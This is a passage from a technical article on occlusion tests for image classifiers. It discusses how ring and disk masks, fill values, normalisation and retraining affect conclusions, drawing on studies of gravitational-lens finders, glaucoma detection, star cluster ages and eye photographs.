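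The disk also removes the lens galaxy, which most of the rings leave largely visible. Even Network A may have learned to compare the galaxy with the arc. The colour test of Jacobs and colleagues makes this plausible. They multiplied the brightness in each band by a random factor, and the mean lens score stayed above 0.9 until the typical change exceeded 20%. They suggest that the networks learned the typical combination of a red galaxy and a blue source. The network can compare those colours only if both objects are visible, although it could also have learned the arc's colour alone.

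A few more masks would help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Different Einstein radii | Scale the ring to the Einstein radius of each lens | The ring costs almost as much as a disk that covers the arcs |
| Redundant images of the source | Hide each image separately, then both | Each costs little alone, but hiding both costs a lot |
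| Comparison with the lens galaxy | Hide only the galaxy, only the arcs, then both | Hiding the galaxy costs a lot although the arcs are visible, and the separate losses add up to more than the joint loss |

More than one explanation may be correct, so the tester should run all the masks on the same lenses and record the logits. Showing the network only the arcs would be a useful further check, because if the logit gap stays high, the network does not need the galaxy. The masks work best on lenses with large Einstein radii, because at small radii the blur mixes the galaxy's light with the arcs' light.

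With simulated lenses, a tester could avoid some of the masks by leaving one image of the source out of the simulation and keeping everything else. Jacobs and colleagues also made test lenses with a synthetic lensing galaxy, which could be left out instead. Both versions would have natural-looking sky where a mask leaves a black patch.

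## What the replaced pixels do to the result

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so a mask has to replace the pixels it covers. The resulting image may be unlike anything in the network's training set. The drop R(M) combines the effect of losing the original pixels with the effect of adding the new ones, and a single measurement of R(M) is not enough to separate them.

### What zero looks like

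In a photograph with values from 0 to 1, zero is black. In an astronomical image with the background subtracted, zero is blank sky. If the software has already subtracted the image's mean and divided by its standard deviation, zero is the mean brightness of that image.

Jacobs and colleagues describe normalising each band in this way for their noise test but do not say whether they zeroed the masked pixels before or after normalising. The two orders may give similar fill values, since most of a lens cutout is sky. Either value leaves a dark patch with a sharp edge on the lens galaxy. Far from the centre, masked pixels are hard to tell from the nearly blank sky around them. The outer rings are therefore a poor check for artefacts near the centre, although they hide more pixels.

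A neutral-looking fill can also count as evidence. Waqas avoided grey patches because the network had to detect clouds, and grey patches resemble clouds in a night sky. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that black or solid-colour patches on tissue slides look like areas without tissue and distort the resulting map.

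The edge of the mask adds a contour to the image. Even with blurred patches, Waqas found the strongest responses where a patch crossed the border of the black area around the sky, and dismissed them as artefacts.

### Normalising after masking

Masking can also alter the pixels that remain visible. Suppose a fraction f of the pixels is zero and the visible pixels have mean b and standard deviation s. Waqas gives the mean m and variance σ² of the whole image as

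m = (1 − f)b

σ² = (1 − f)s² + f(1 − f)b²

The first term of the variance comes from differences among the visible pixels, and the second from the difference between the visible pixels and the masked pixels, which are set to zero. In Waqas's frames, a permanent mask around the circular sky covers about 35% of the image. The standard deviation of the whole frame is therefore at least 0.73 times its mean, even if the sky is uniform. For this reason, Waqas calculated brightness and contrast from the sky pixels only.

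If the software normalises after masking, each visible pixel v becomes (v − m)/σ, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the masked image. A mask in the centre therefore changes the input in the corners too. In a made-up cutout, the sky has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the 182 pixels within 2 arcseconds of the centre have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. Zeroing this disk, which covers less than 2% of the image, lowers the standard deviation of the whole image from 3.15 to 0.99, so the sky noise after normalisation is 3.2 times as strong as it would be without the mask.

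Stronger sky noise could affect the disk curves of the lens-finders. Network B tends to classify noisy images as non-lenses, so the noise might explain part of the early decline in its curve. Noise could not by itself explain Network A's score of 0.12, because it moves that network's scores towards 0.5.

The tester can avoid the problem by calculating the mean and standard deviation once, on the intact image, and using them for every mask. The normalized sky values will still depend on the hidden lens, because a brighter lens gives a larger standard deviation. Using the same constants for every image in the survey would remove this dependence, but they suit only a network trained with them.

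### Could a blank ring pass for a feature?

A dark ring across a smooth elliptical galaxy leaves a bright core surrounded by a separate band of light, which looks a little like an Einstein ring. The flat non-lens curves show that the lens-finders did not often misclassify these masked galaxies as lenses, but a blank ring could still make them more likely to classify any image as a non-lens.

Such a push would be hard to see in the non-lens scores. Suppose a blank ring lowers the lens logit by 3 relative to the non-lens logit in every image. A non-lens image's correct-class score would rise from 0.99 to 0.9995, a change too small to see on a plot. A lens image's score would fall from 0.99 to 0.83, or from 0.88 to 0.27. Recording the logits for the non-lens images would reveal the artefact.

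Like the noise test, the blur test makes such a push less likely for Network A. Blurring lowered its non-lens scores below 0.5, so it began to misclassify ordinary galaxies as lenses. Network A therefore does not classify every unfamiliar image as a non-lens, although it could still react differently to a blank ring. Such a push remains a concern for Network B because of its response to noise.

Simulated images allow a cleaner test, because the tester can fill the ring with the corresponding pixels from the original galaxy image, which lacks the simulated source. This removes the arc inside the ring and leaves the galaxy intact. If the dip is as deep as when the ring is filled with zeros, the blank pixels did not cause it.

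### How much the fill matters

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect on photographs by blacking out squares of 16 by 16 pixels in 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The predictions of a ResNet-50 had largely lost their connection to the content once a quarter of the image was hidden, and with half hidden they shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first, so the loss of evidence is unlikely to be the main cause. Jain and colleagues call this effect missingness bias.

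Filling the squares with the mean colour of the data set, a random colour per image or a random colour per pixel gave similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. The fill colour also changed which regions seemed important. Jain and colleagues made maps for a ResNet-50 in eight fill colours using LIME, a method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the outputs. The most important regions agreed between colours barely more than they did in random maps.

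These figures probably overstate the danger for a single ring. A ring 5 pixels wide with an inner radius of 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a lens cutout and does not form a crossword-like grid. But a lens-finder has only two classes, so any bias must favour one of them.

Jain and colleagues recommend vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each as a token. The tester can drop the tokens of the hidden patches, so no fill is needed. Dropping tokens greatly reduced the bias, but it does not work for convolutional networks and is too coarse for thin rings. If a 100-pixel cutout is enlarged to 224 pixels, a 16-pixel patch spans about 7 original pixels, more than the width of either ring that Jacobs and colleagues mention.

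Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared 40 setups for hiding image regions, which differed in the replacement pixels, the number of regions and the network. They used each setup to rank the same saliency methods on 100 ImageNet photographs. Hiding the most influential regions first gave 17 different rankings, and hiding the least influential first gave 23. Combining both orders in one measure reduced the number to 7.

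They also hid random regions and measured how much the score for the original class dropped. The fill affected the result most, with a typical variation of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions. The regions were squares or segments that followed the image content, so the figure for shape may not apply to rings. Training also mattered. Two ResNet-50s reacted differently to flat patches, and the one trained on heavily altered images had apparently learned to ignore them. A person therefore cannot tell by eye which fill will disrupt a network.

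Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that the fill can change which pixels look most important, even for a network that only adds up weighted pixels. Setting pixel i to zero lowers the output by wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is its weight and xᵢ its value. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 1 and a value of 10, and another has a weight of 3 and a value of 1. Zeroing lowers the output by 10 for the first pixel and 3 for the second, so the first looks more important. Noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second does. Both results are valid because zeroing removes a pixel's value, while noise disturbs it.

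Picard and colleagues found a trade-off in a ResNet-50 between removing information and keeping the image similar to the training data. They measured similarity in the network's own features. None of the existing fills they tested, including inpainting, did well on both. Inpainting generates a plausible replacement from the rest of the image.

An extreme fill can hide real differences, as a test on breast MRI scans shows. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) hid patches of the scans either at random or in the order given by Grad-CAM, most important first. They averaged the classifier's confidence over the whole sequence, so a lower average means confidence fell faster.

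| Fill | Random order | Grad-CAM order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below the normal range | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.008 |
| White, far above the normal range | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| No fill, patches excluded inside the transformer | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

With the black fill, hiding random patches did almost as much damage as hiding the supposedly important ones. This seems to happen mainly because the fill value never occurs in a real scan. Poolpol and colleagues blame fixed-intensity fills in general, but the lowest intensity in the image is also a fixed value, and filling with it separated random from important patches nearly as well as excluding the patches did. The classifier was only 57% accurate on 116 test samples, so the exact figures may not carry over to better models.

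### When the mask's shape reveals the class

A mask's outline can reveal what an image shows. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a ResNet-18 only on black-and-white masks derived from saliency maps of small photographs. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the best masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. The masks followed the objects' shapes closely enough to make the objects identifiable.

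If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after filling, the information that x′ carries about the class is

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The first term is the information in the pixels once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask. The third offsets the second if the filled image does not reveal the mask. A fixed fill colour makes the mask obvious, so the third term is close to zero and does not offset the information leaked by the mask. In one experiment, a network with three convolutional layers identified the filled pixels almost without error.

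Rong and colleagues reduced the leak with a fill that is harder to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour, 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise. They ranked saliency methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. In retrained networks, the rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new fill. Without retraining, it rose almost as much, from 0.01 to 0.58. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* still used this fill in 2026 to guard against leakage.

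A ring with the same radius and position in every image carries no information about the class, but scaling the ring to each lens's Einstein radius can reveal it. Non-lenses have no Einstein radius, and if they all received a default ring, its size would identify them. The tester can avoid this by drawing the non-lenses' radii at random from those of the lenses. The risk is greatest if someone retrains the network on the masked images, since it could then learn to classify them by ring size.

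### Choosing a different fill

The mean is a common alternative to zero, but the result depends on which pixels are averaged. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring hidden segments and found that filling each segment with its own mean hid less than using any single colour for all of them, especially when the segments were small and nearly uniform. In a ring mask, the mean can also create a false feature. If an arc fills a quarter of the ring, replacing every pixel with the ring's mean spreads the arc's light all the way round the galaxy, producing a faint Einstein ring. The median avoids this as long as the arc covers less than half of the ring.

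Filling the hidden region with random noise assumes that the region could have been featureless background. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) calculates the noise separately for each image to keep the result close to the training data. In a lens cutout, noise that matches the sky would look natural at large radii, but over the galaxy it would leave a hole nearly as dark as zeros do.

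Filling the mask with a blurred copy of the image is suitable when the evidence lies in fine detail. This was reasonable for Waqas, since blurring removes stars and keeps the brightness of the sky. It is less suitable for arcs, which the lens-finders could still recognise until the blurring kernel was about 5 pixels wide. Any blur of the intact image also leaves some of the arc's light inside the mask.

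The neighbour-based fill of Rong and colleagues should work better for a ring, because it interpolates between the galaxy's light on the inside and the light on the outside. It would also carry into the ring any arc light that the blur has spread past the mask's edges, so a 5-pixel ring is safer than a 3-pixel one. The fill does not suit a disk, because a weighted mean of neighbours, apart from the added noise, can never be brighter than the brightest pixel on the rim. A plateau would therefore replace the galaxy's central peak.

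Generative models can produce more realistic fills. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) describes earlier work with models that learn to replace hidden pixels according to the distribution of the original data. Sampling from this conditional distribution means drawing many fills that fit the visible part of the image and averaging the network's output over them. Blücher and colleagues compared this kind of fill with pieces of random training images. The random pieces contained real image content but didn't match their surroundings, and the scores fell steeply. A diffusion model, which fits the new pixels to their surroundings, kept the scores highest.

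Blücher and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of a reliable fill, but a fill that restores the hidden evidence would also score highly. If half of an arc is visible, a good generative model may draw the other half, and the lens score will hardly change. That result is correct if the tester wants to know how much information the hidden half adds, but misleading if the aim is to learn whether the network uses those pixels. A generative model trained on ordinary survey galaxies would rarely draw an arc without a visible clue, while one trained on equal numbers of lenses and non-lenses would often do so.

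Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) object in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* that generated images can look plausible but still lie outside the training distribution, and that generating them is slow. They keep the simple fills and give each masked image an inlier score, from 0 for a completely grey image to 1 for the original. They multiply the class score by this number to reduce the influence of unfamiliar images. In a ring test, however, subtracting the reduced score from the unmasked one makes the artefact worse, because less familiar images produce larger drops.

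### Controls for a ring or disk test

The simplest control is to repeat the test with several fills. *MambaLIFT* (2026) did this when comparing saliency methods, replacing the mean colour with a strong blur and changing nothing else. For a lens-finder, a useful set would be zeros, sky noise and the neighbour-based fill. If the ring curve dips at the same radius with all of them, the dip's location is probably real, while differences in its depth show how much the fill contributes.

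Different fills may share an artefact, so agreement between them does not prove a result. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tested several replacement values on medical images but could not determine whether confidence dropped because of the lost pixels or the unnatural input. It concluded that such tests should not be used as a measure of medically meaningful explanations.

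A mask with soft edges reduces the artificial contour by blending the image into the fill over several pixels. *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) tested such masks on ImageNet with three convolutional networks and, as the title indicates, found that they improve explanations. In the Dark Energy Survey images, a natural-looking edge would need to be about as wide as the blur, or 4 pixels. A 5-pixel ring with such an edge on both sides would have no fully hidden pixels, so soft edges are more practical for disks and wide rings.

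Moving the same mask off the object shows whether the mask's shape alone affects the score. With a zero fill, however, a ring on empty sky has almost no contrast, so it changes the image too little to be a good control. The tester could instead set the ring's pixels below the sky level by the same amount that zero lies below the galaxy's light. Placing the ring on a galaxy without arcs also avoids the problem.

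Random masks of equal area provide a baseline for the damage that any mask does. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used such a baseline and found that the score falls both because information is removed and because the replaced pixels are isolated. Scattered pixels would therefore be an unfair comparison for a ring. A ring 5 pixels wide with an inner radius of 5 pixels hides 236 pixels and has a border about 120 pixel sides long. The same number of pixels, scattered so that none touched, would have a border 944 sides long, almost eight times as much artificial contour. A few compact patches in random places, with a similar total area and border length, would be a fairer comparison.

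## Retraining the network on masked images

Retraining the network on masked images removes many of the artefacts of masking. If every training image has the same black disk in the middle, the disk is no longer unfamiliar input. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the retrained network is different from the original.

### Use by a network and availability in the image

An occlusion test on a trained network shows what that network uses, while a test with retraining shows what a network can learn from the visible pixels. The results can differ widely if two parts of an image carry the same evidence. Suppose a network's output is x₁, and x₂ is a near copy of x₁ in every image. Hiding x₂ does not change the output, so this network does not use x₂. But if the tester hides x₁ and retrains, the new network will rely on x₂ and do almost as well.

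*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction for Shapley values. x₂ gets no credit if the tester replaces a hidden input with values drawn independently of the visible ones, but it does get credit if the replacements have to fit the visible inputs, because it reveals what x₁ probably was. The paper argues that the right choice depends on whether the explanation should be true to the model or true to the data. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacements for almost all purposes, because the alternative confuses association with causation. For managing risk, Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer replacements that fit the visible inputs, because independent ones produce combinations that never occur in the data.

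Testing both the original network and a retrained one with the same mask is more informative than testing either alone. Retraining could have produced the original network, so a well-retrained network should score at least as high as the original on the masked images.

| Original network on masked images | Retrained network on masked images | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | Much worse | The original network used the region, and the rest of the image cannot replace it |
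| Much worse | As good as on whole images | The original network used the region or reacted to the mask, and the rest of the image holds a substitute |
| As good as on whole images | As good as on whole images | Neither network needs the region |
| As good as on whole images | Much worse | The retraining failed |

The argument behind the first row is that if no network can match the original's accuracy without the hidden pixels, the original must have been using them. In practice the tester knows only that one retrained network fell short, so the strength of the argument depends on how well that network was retrained.

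### Remove and retrain

To compare saliency maps, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced the remove-and-retrain test in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They computed a map for every training and test image and replaced the 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels ranked most important with the mean colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on each altered data set and measured their accuracy. If a map marks the pixels that matter, accuracy should fall steeply.

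A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held most of the evidence, but the original network could hardly use it. A tester who saw only the fall to 0.5% might wrongly conclude that removing the pixels had destroyed the information.

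Hooker and colleagues also tried the method on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four carry information about the class. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until they began removing the informative inputs. They present this as a failure of the test without retraining, but the original model was using the "uninformative" inputs. All 16 inputs share a common source of noise, and the best linear model subtracts that noise using the 12 inputs that contain little else, so removing them harms the model. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative inputs with one another. Both results are correct, but only the test without retraining measures what the original model relied on.

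Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the saliency maps. *GANMEX* (2020) explains that remove-and-retrain therefore indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, whereas a test without retraining measures a particular network. Hooker and colleagues also point out redundancy as a limitation, which is why they tested a range of percentages.

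*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives an example that shows how much the answers to the two questions can differ. An image has two pixels, and its class depends only on the first. One saliency map correctly marks the pixel a network relies on, which is sometimes the second. Removing the second pixel leaves the first to identify the class, so a retrained network classifies perfectly and the correct map scores poorly. A rule that always removes the first pixel, regardless of which one the network relies on, scores better.

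Song and colleagues also found that the shape of the removed area matters a great deal. They removed random pixels from bird photographs, either scattered or in one solid rectangle, and retrained the network.

| Share of pixels removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Neither mask depends on any network, so the difference comes from the images. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, while a rectangle can hide the whole bird. Blurring a saliency map lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. A disk may likewise lower a retrained network's accuracy more than a thin ring of equal area, because the ring leaves visible pixels close by on both sides. Neither shape reveals the class if its size and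 position are fixed, so a retrained network has to classify the image from the remaining pixels.

### Glaucoma with the optic nerve head hidden

The fullest comparison of disk masks with and without retraining comes from eye imaging. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and eye doctors look for it mainly at the nerve head (the optic disc), the round spot where the nerve leaves the eye. The hollow in the middle of the nerve head, called the cup, widens as nerve fibres die. The vertical cup-to-disc ratio, the height of the cup divided by that of the disc, is therefore an important risk factor.

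Hemelings, Elen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning on fundus images detects glaucoma beyond the optic disc*, trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs of the retina from a clinic in Leuven. They trained some to estimate the cup-to-disc ratio, using 23,930 images from 6,486 patients, and others to detect glaucoma, using 13,551 images from 3,592 patients. They automatically located the nerve head in each photograph and centred a black disk on it, with a diameter of 10 to 60% of the image width. The abstract gives these figures as radii, but the method section gives them as diameters, which fit the results better. On average, the nerve head is about 23% as high as the image, so a 20% disk leaves a thin rim of it visible and a 30% disk usually hides it all.

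The researchers trained a new network for each disk size, and another set for inverse disk masks, which show only the centre. They also tested the original networks on images with the nerve head hidden. For the cup-to-disc ratio, they report R², the share of the variation between images that the predictions explain.

| What the network sees | R² with retraining | R² without retraining |
|---|---|---|
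| Whole image | 77% | 77% (the original network) |
| Everything outside a 20% disk | no figure in the text | 0% |
| Everything outside a 60% disk | 37% | 17% |
| Only a central disk of 2.5% | 13% | not tested |
| Only a central disk of 30% | 77% | not tested |

With retraining, the largest drop came between 20% and 30%, where the mask covers the last of the nerve head. At 60%, the mask hides both the cup and the disc whose ratio the network has to estimate, yet the network's average error is 0.142, against 0.19 for always predicting the mean. This is probably because the retinal nerve fibre layer, which spreads out from the nerve head, thins as the cup grows and so carries some of the same information.

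Without retraining, R² is zero with a 20% disk and 17% with a 60% disk, although the larger disk hides everything the smaller one does and much more. Hiding more of the image cannot add evidence, so the rise must come from how the original network responds to the mask. Hemelings and colleagues attribute the zero to the 20% disk obscuring the border of the nerve head, but the 60% disk hides that border completely, so losing it cannot explain why the smaller disk lowers R² more.

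A more plausible explanation is that the network measured the edge of the small disk as if it were the edge of a very large cup. The small disk nearly fills the nerve head, so its edge is about where the edge of such a cup would be. The edge of a 60% disk is far out in the retina, where no cup could be, so it should interfere less with the remaining evidence. Some training images had random patches cut out, so the network had seen blank areas before, but not a blank circle centred on the nerve head.

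The predictions would help to test whether the network treats the 20% disk as a cup. If it does, it should predict high ratios for nearly every eye. A uniform shift can reduce R², under the usual formula, to zero or below even if the network still ranks the eyes correctly. The shift would not change the correlation between predicted and true ratios, so reporting that correlation next to R² would distinguish a shift in the predictions from a loss of evidence.

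The glaucoma results support the distinction. They are reported as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with glaucoma gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC. The AUC was 0.94 on whole images. After retraining, it was 0.88 with a 30% disk mask and 0.87 with a 60% disk mask (the abstract gives 0.88), and it did not differ significantly between disk sizes from 30% upwards. The original network did almost as well on masked images. The largest gap in AUC between the two networks was 0.03, with a 40% disk.

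The original glaucoma network had an AUC of at least about 0.84 with the 60% disk masking the images. It had no chance to learn anything new from the masked images, so it must already have been able to use the retina outside the nerve head. Retraining alone could not have shown this. Even with retraining, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87, which suggests that the original network also used something in or near the nerve head that the rest of the retina cannot replace.

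The results with inverse disks suggest a good deal of redundancy. With a central disk 20% of the image wide, showing only the disk and hiding only the disk already gave AUCs with overlapping confidence intervals. Showing only a central spot 1% of the image wide, about 5 pixels across, still gave an AUC of 0.67. A spot that small can show little more than a colour, so it is unclear what the network learned from it.

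Age is one possible explanation for the network's performance on masked images. In this clinic's data, none of the patients under 20 had glaucoma, while 82% of those aged 80 or over did, and earlier studies showed that networks can estimate a person's age from a retinal photograph. Hemelings and colleagues argue that their network makes only limited use of age, because its performance is higher than the correlation of 0.56 between age and glaucoma. But an AUC and a correlation are on different scales, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. Based on the five age groups they report, ranking people by age group alone would give an AUC of roughly 0.78. Age could therefore account for much of the AUC of 0.87 that the network reached with the largest disk mask. Age is less of a problem for the cup-to-disc ratio, because its correlation with age is 0.29, so age would explain only about 8%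 of the variation.

Hemelings and colleagues also tested the glaucoma networks on REFUGE, a public set of 1,200 photographs taken with two types of camera, of which 120 show glaucoma. The AUC was 0.87 on whole images and 0.80 with the 60% disk applied. Some of what the networks learned from the outer retina therefore applies to other photographs, so a quirk of the Leuven photographs is an unlikely explanation. Age remains a possible one, and a test set in which patients with and without glaucoma had the same ages would be a better check. The paper calls its evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for that reason, although the general finding is probably right.

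They also made gradient-based saliency maps for the networks, aligned them on the nerve head, mirrored those from left eyes and averaged them over the test images. For whole images, the cup-to-disc map was concentrated inside the nerve head, in its upper and lower parts on the side towards the temple. The glaucoma map was more diffuse. As the black disk grew, both maps shifted to the areas above and below it where the nerve fibre layer is thickest and where glaucoma often causes damage. The shift makes anatomical sense, but because each map describes a different network, it shows only that the retrained networks learned to use other evidence, not that the original network had used it.

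### The ages of star clusters

In *To What Extent Are Star Cluster Ages Encoded in Their Environments?*, Viaña, Lee and colleagues (2026) used disk masks more to learn about star clusters than about the network. They wanted to know whether a network could estimate a cluster's age, meaning how long ago its stars formed together, from its surroundings alone. Young clusters tend to sit among gas, dust and other young clusters, while old ones sit in smoother fields.

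Viaña and colleagues used Hubble images of 8,651 clusters and loose groups of young stars in 15 nearby galaxies, each cut out at 112 by 112 pixels in five filters. The age labels came from earlier work that fitted models to each cluster's brightness in the five filters, measured inside a circular aperture 8 pixels in diameter. They covered the centre of each image with disks of 0 to 80 pixels in diameter and trained five networks for every disk size. They then repeated this with the five filters averaged into a single image, to remove the colours on which the labels depend.

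They report errors in dex, where 1 dex is a factor of ten in age. Always guessing the mean age gives a scatter of about 1.2 dex. If s is a network's scatter and b is the scatter from always guessing the mean, then 1 − s²/b² is the share of the variation the network explains, much like R² in the glaucoma study.

| Input | Scatter (dex) | Typical error factor | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five filters, whole image | 0.45 | 2.8 | 86% |
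| Five filters, only the central 12 pixels | 0.33 | 2.1 | 92% |
| Combined filters, whole image | about 0.8 | 6 | 56% |
| Combined filters, only the central 24 pixels | 0.74 | 5.5 | 62% |
| Combined filters, central 12 pixels hidden | about 0.9 | 8 | 44% |
| Combined filters, central 24 pixels hidden | about 1.0 | 10 | 31% |
| Constant guess | about 1.2 | 16 | 0% |

With five filters, the error rose most steeply as the disk grew from 0 to 8 pixels, the size of the aperture. In the combined images, the change in slope at 8 pixels was much weaker. Viaña and colleagues suggest that the networks had implicitly learned the aperture. The match is reassuring, but it may result more from the labels than from the networks. The earlier work had calculated the ages from the light inside those 8 pixels, so hiding them removes the measurements behind the label, and any competent network should lose accuracy.

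With the central 24 pixels hidden, the scatter is about 1.0 dex, compared with 1.2 dex for a constant guess. Almost none of the cluster's own light is left at that mask size, and the filters are combined, so the network has to rely on the pattern of light in the surroundings. As a control, Viaña and colleagues trained networks on the same images with the ages shuffled at random. These networks had the same scatter as the constant guess, so the improvement to 1.0 dex does not come from the architecture or the training procedure.

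However, the control cannot rule out leakage between the training and test images. Young clusters often lie close together, so their cutouts can overlap, and some pixels may appear in both sets. A network that memorised a patch of sky and the age of a cluster there could then do well on a neighbouring cluster, which is probably of similar age. Shuffling the ages breaks this link too, so the control would give the same result with or without leakage. Viaña and colleagues mention the overlap, expect its effect to be limited, and plan a stricter split. Holding out entire galaxies would be the clearest solution, and would also prevent a network from identifying a galaxy by its texture and predicting the typical age of its clusters.

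Much of the information in the surroundings is about very young and very old clusters, which can look similarly red. When Viaña and colleagues left out clusters younger than 10 million or older than about 3 billion years, the constant guess had a scatter of about 0.6 dex, and networks that saw only the surroundings had a scatter of about 0.54 dex. The surroundings therefore accounted for 19% of the variation, compared with 31% in the full sample. The curves had the same general shape for the nearest and the most distant galaxies.

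The table also shows that a retrained network does not always use all the information in the visible pixels. The whole image includes the central 12 pixels, so the best possible network would do at least as well with the whole image. Yet hiding the surroundings reduced the scatter from 0.45 to 0.33 dex. Evidently, the less useful pixels interfered with training on whole images, or the networks needed more data or different settings to use those pixels well. Viaña and colleagues kept the architecture and settings the same so that they could compare the cases. Each score is therefore a lower limit on the accuracy that the visible pixels allow, and the shortfall may differ from mask to mask.

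Normalising after masking may also have helped the networks that saw only the surroundings. Viaña and colleagues scaled the visible pixels of each image to run from 0 to 1, so the faint surroundings fill much more of the range once a disk covers the bright cluster. This is harmless when testing what the surroundings contain, but it is another reason not to assume that the network trained on whole images used the surroundings. Viaña and colleagues did not test that network on masked images.

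### Photographs of the front of the eye

Comparing the centre of an image with its surround is difficult because their areas usually differ. In *Detecting hidden signs of diabetes in external eye photographs*, Babenko, Mitani and colleagues (2020) therefore matched the number of visible pixels. They trained networks on photographs of the front of the eye from 145,832 patients with diabetes. The networks had to detect poor blood sugar control and three grades or types of diabetic damage to the retina, which is at the back of the eye and not directly visible in these photographs. On these four tasks, their AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.79 in the main test set. A fifth task, detecting cataract, was a positive control, because a cataract clouds the lens behind the pupil and the evidence for it should be in the middle of the image.

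For each amount of masking, the researchers trained one system on images showing only a central circle and another on images showing only an outer rim with the same number of pixels. The centre gave a higher AUC in every task, and the difference was largest for cataract, as expected. Babenko and Hammel (2022), in *Detecting Signs of Disease from External Images of the Eye*, describe the same pattern for the published version of the study, with the AUC falling much faster when masking starts in the centre than at the edge. The published paper, Mitani, Traynis and colleagues (2022), *Detection of signs of disease in external photographs of the eyes*, extends the evaluation to 48,644 patients in four data sets.

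The masks locate the evidence only roughly, since the central circle includes the pupil, the iris and part of the white of the eye. Babenko and colleagues therefore made saliency maps with Grad-CAM and two other gradient-based methods, and averaged them over the 100 highest-scoring positive images in each task. The maps highlighted the pupil for cataract, and the pupil and the areas on either side of it for the retinal diseases. For blood sugar, they highlighted almost only the white of the eye on both sides of the iris, where small blood vessels are easy to see. These images were the easiest for the networks, so the maps may not represent a typical patient. Ring masks could check the blood sugar result. If it is right, hiding a band just outside the iris should reduce performance more than hiding the pupil.

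They also tested whether the networks might simply have been measuring pupil size, which diabetes affects. Adding pupil size to a simple model based on age, sex and similar facts raised its AUC by about 1 percentage point in most cases and by 3 to 4 points in two, but the networks were still clearly better. Testers can run this kind of check whenever they can name the suspected cue and measure it separately.

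Masks can also follow the anatomy. *Topographic Clinical Insights From Deep Learning–Based Geographic Atrophy Progression Prediction* examines geographic atrophy, a disease in which patches of the retina die. The study blacked out the patch, a rim 0.5 millimetres wide around it, or the rest of the image, and retrained the network each time. The rim is in effect a ring mask fitted to each patient. The outline of the blacked-out area still shows the size and shape of the patch, which could help the network predict how fast the patch will grow. To address this, the study also gave the network only the outline of a region, or the region with its pixels in random order.

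### Training on degraded maps of dark matter

Retraining also works with changes other than masks. Aymerich, Kacprzak and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, applied it to weak gravitational lensing, in which matter slightly distorts the shapes of distant galaxies without producing arcs. Astronomers turn these distortions into maps of convergence, a measure of the mass along each line of sight. The network estimates from simulated maps how much matter the universe contains and how strongly that matter clumps. Aymerich and colleagues removed part of the information from the maps, trained a new network and checked how much less precise its estimates became.

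They split the pixels by convergence into a low, a middle and a high range. The middle range contains about 60% of the pixels but was the least useful on its own. Adding it to either of the other ranges, however, improved the estimates considerably. They suggest that the pixels in the low and high ranges form small, isolated patches, and that the middle range restores the larger structures by connecting them. Ring and disk masks can reveal this kind of interaction, but testing each range only by itself would have missed it.

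Removing structures by size showed that the most useful ones were about 8 to 12 megaparsecs across (in units that depend on the expansion rate of the universe). Smaller structures mattered more in maps without noise. The result therefore depends on the quality of the data as well as on the network, as expected of a test that measures what information is available in the images.

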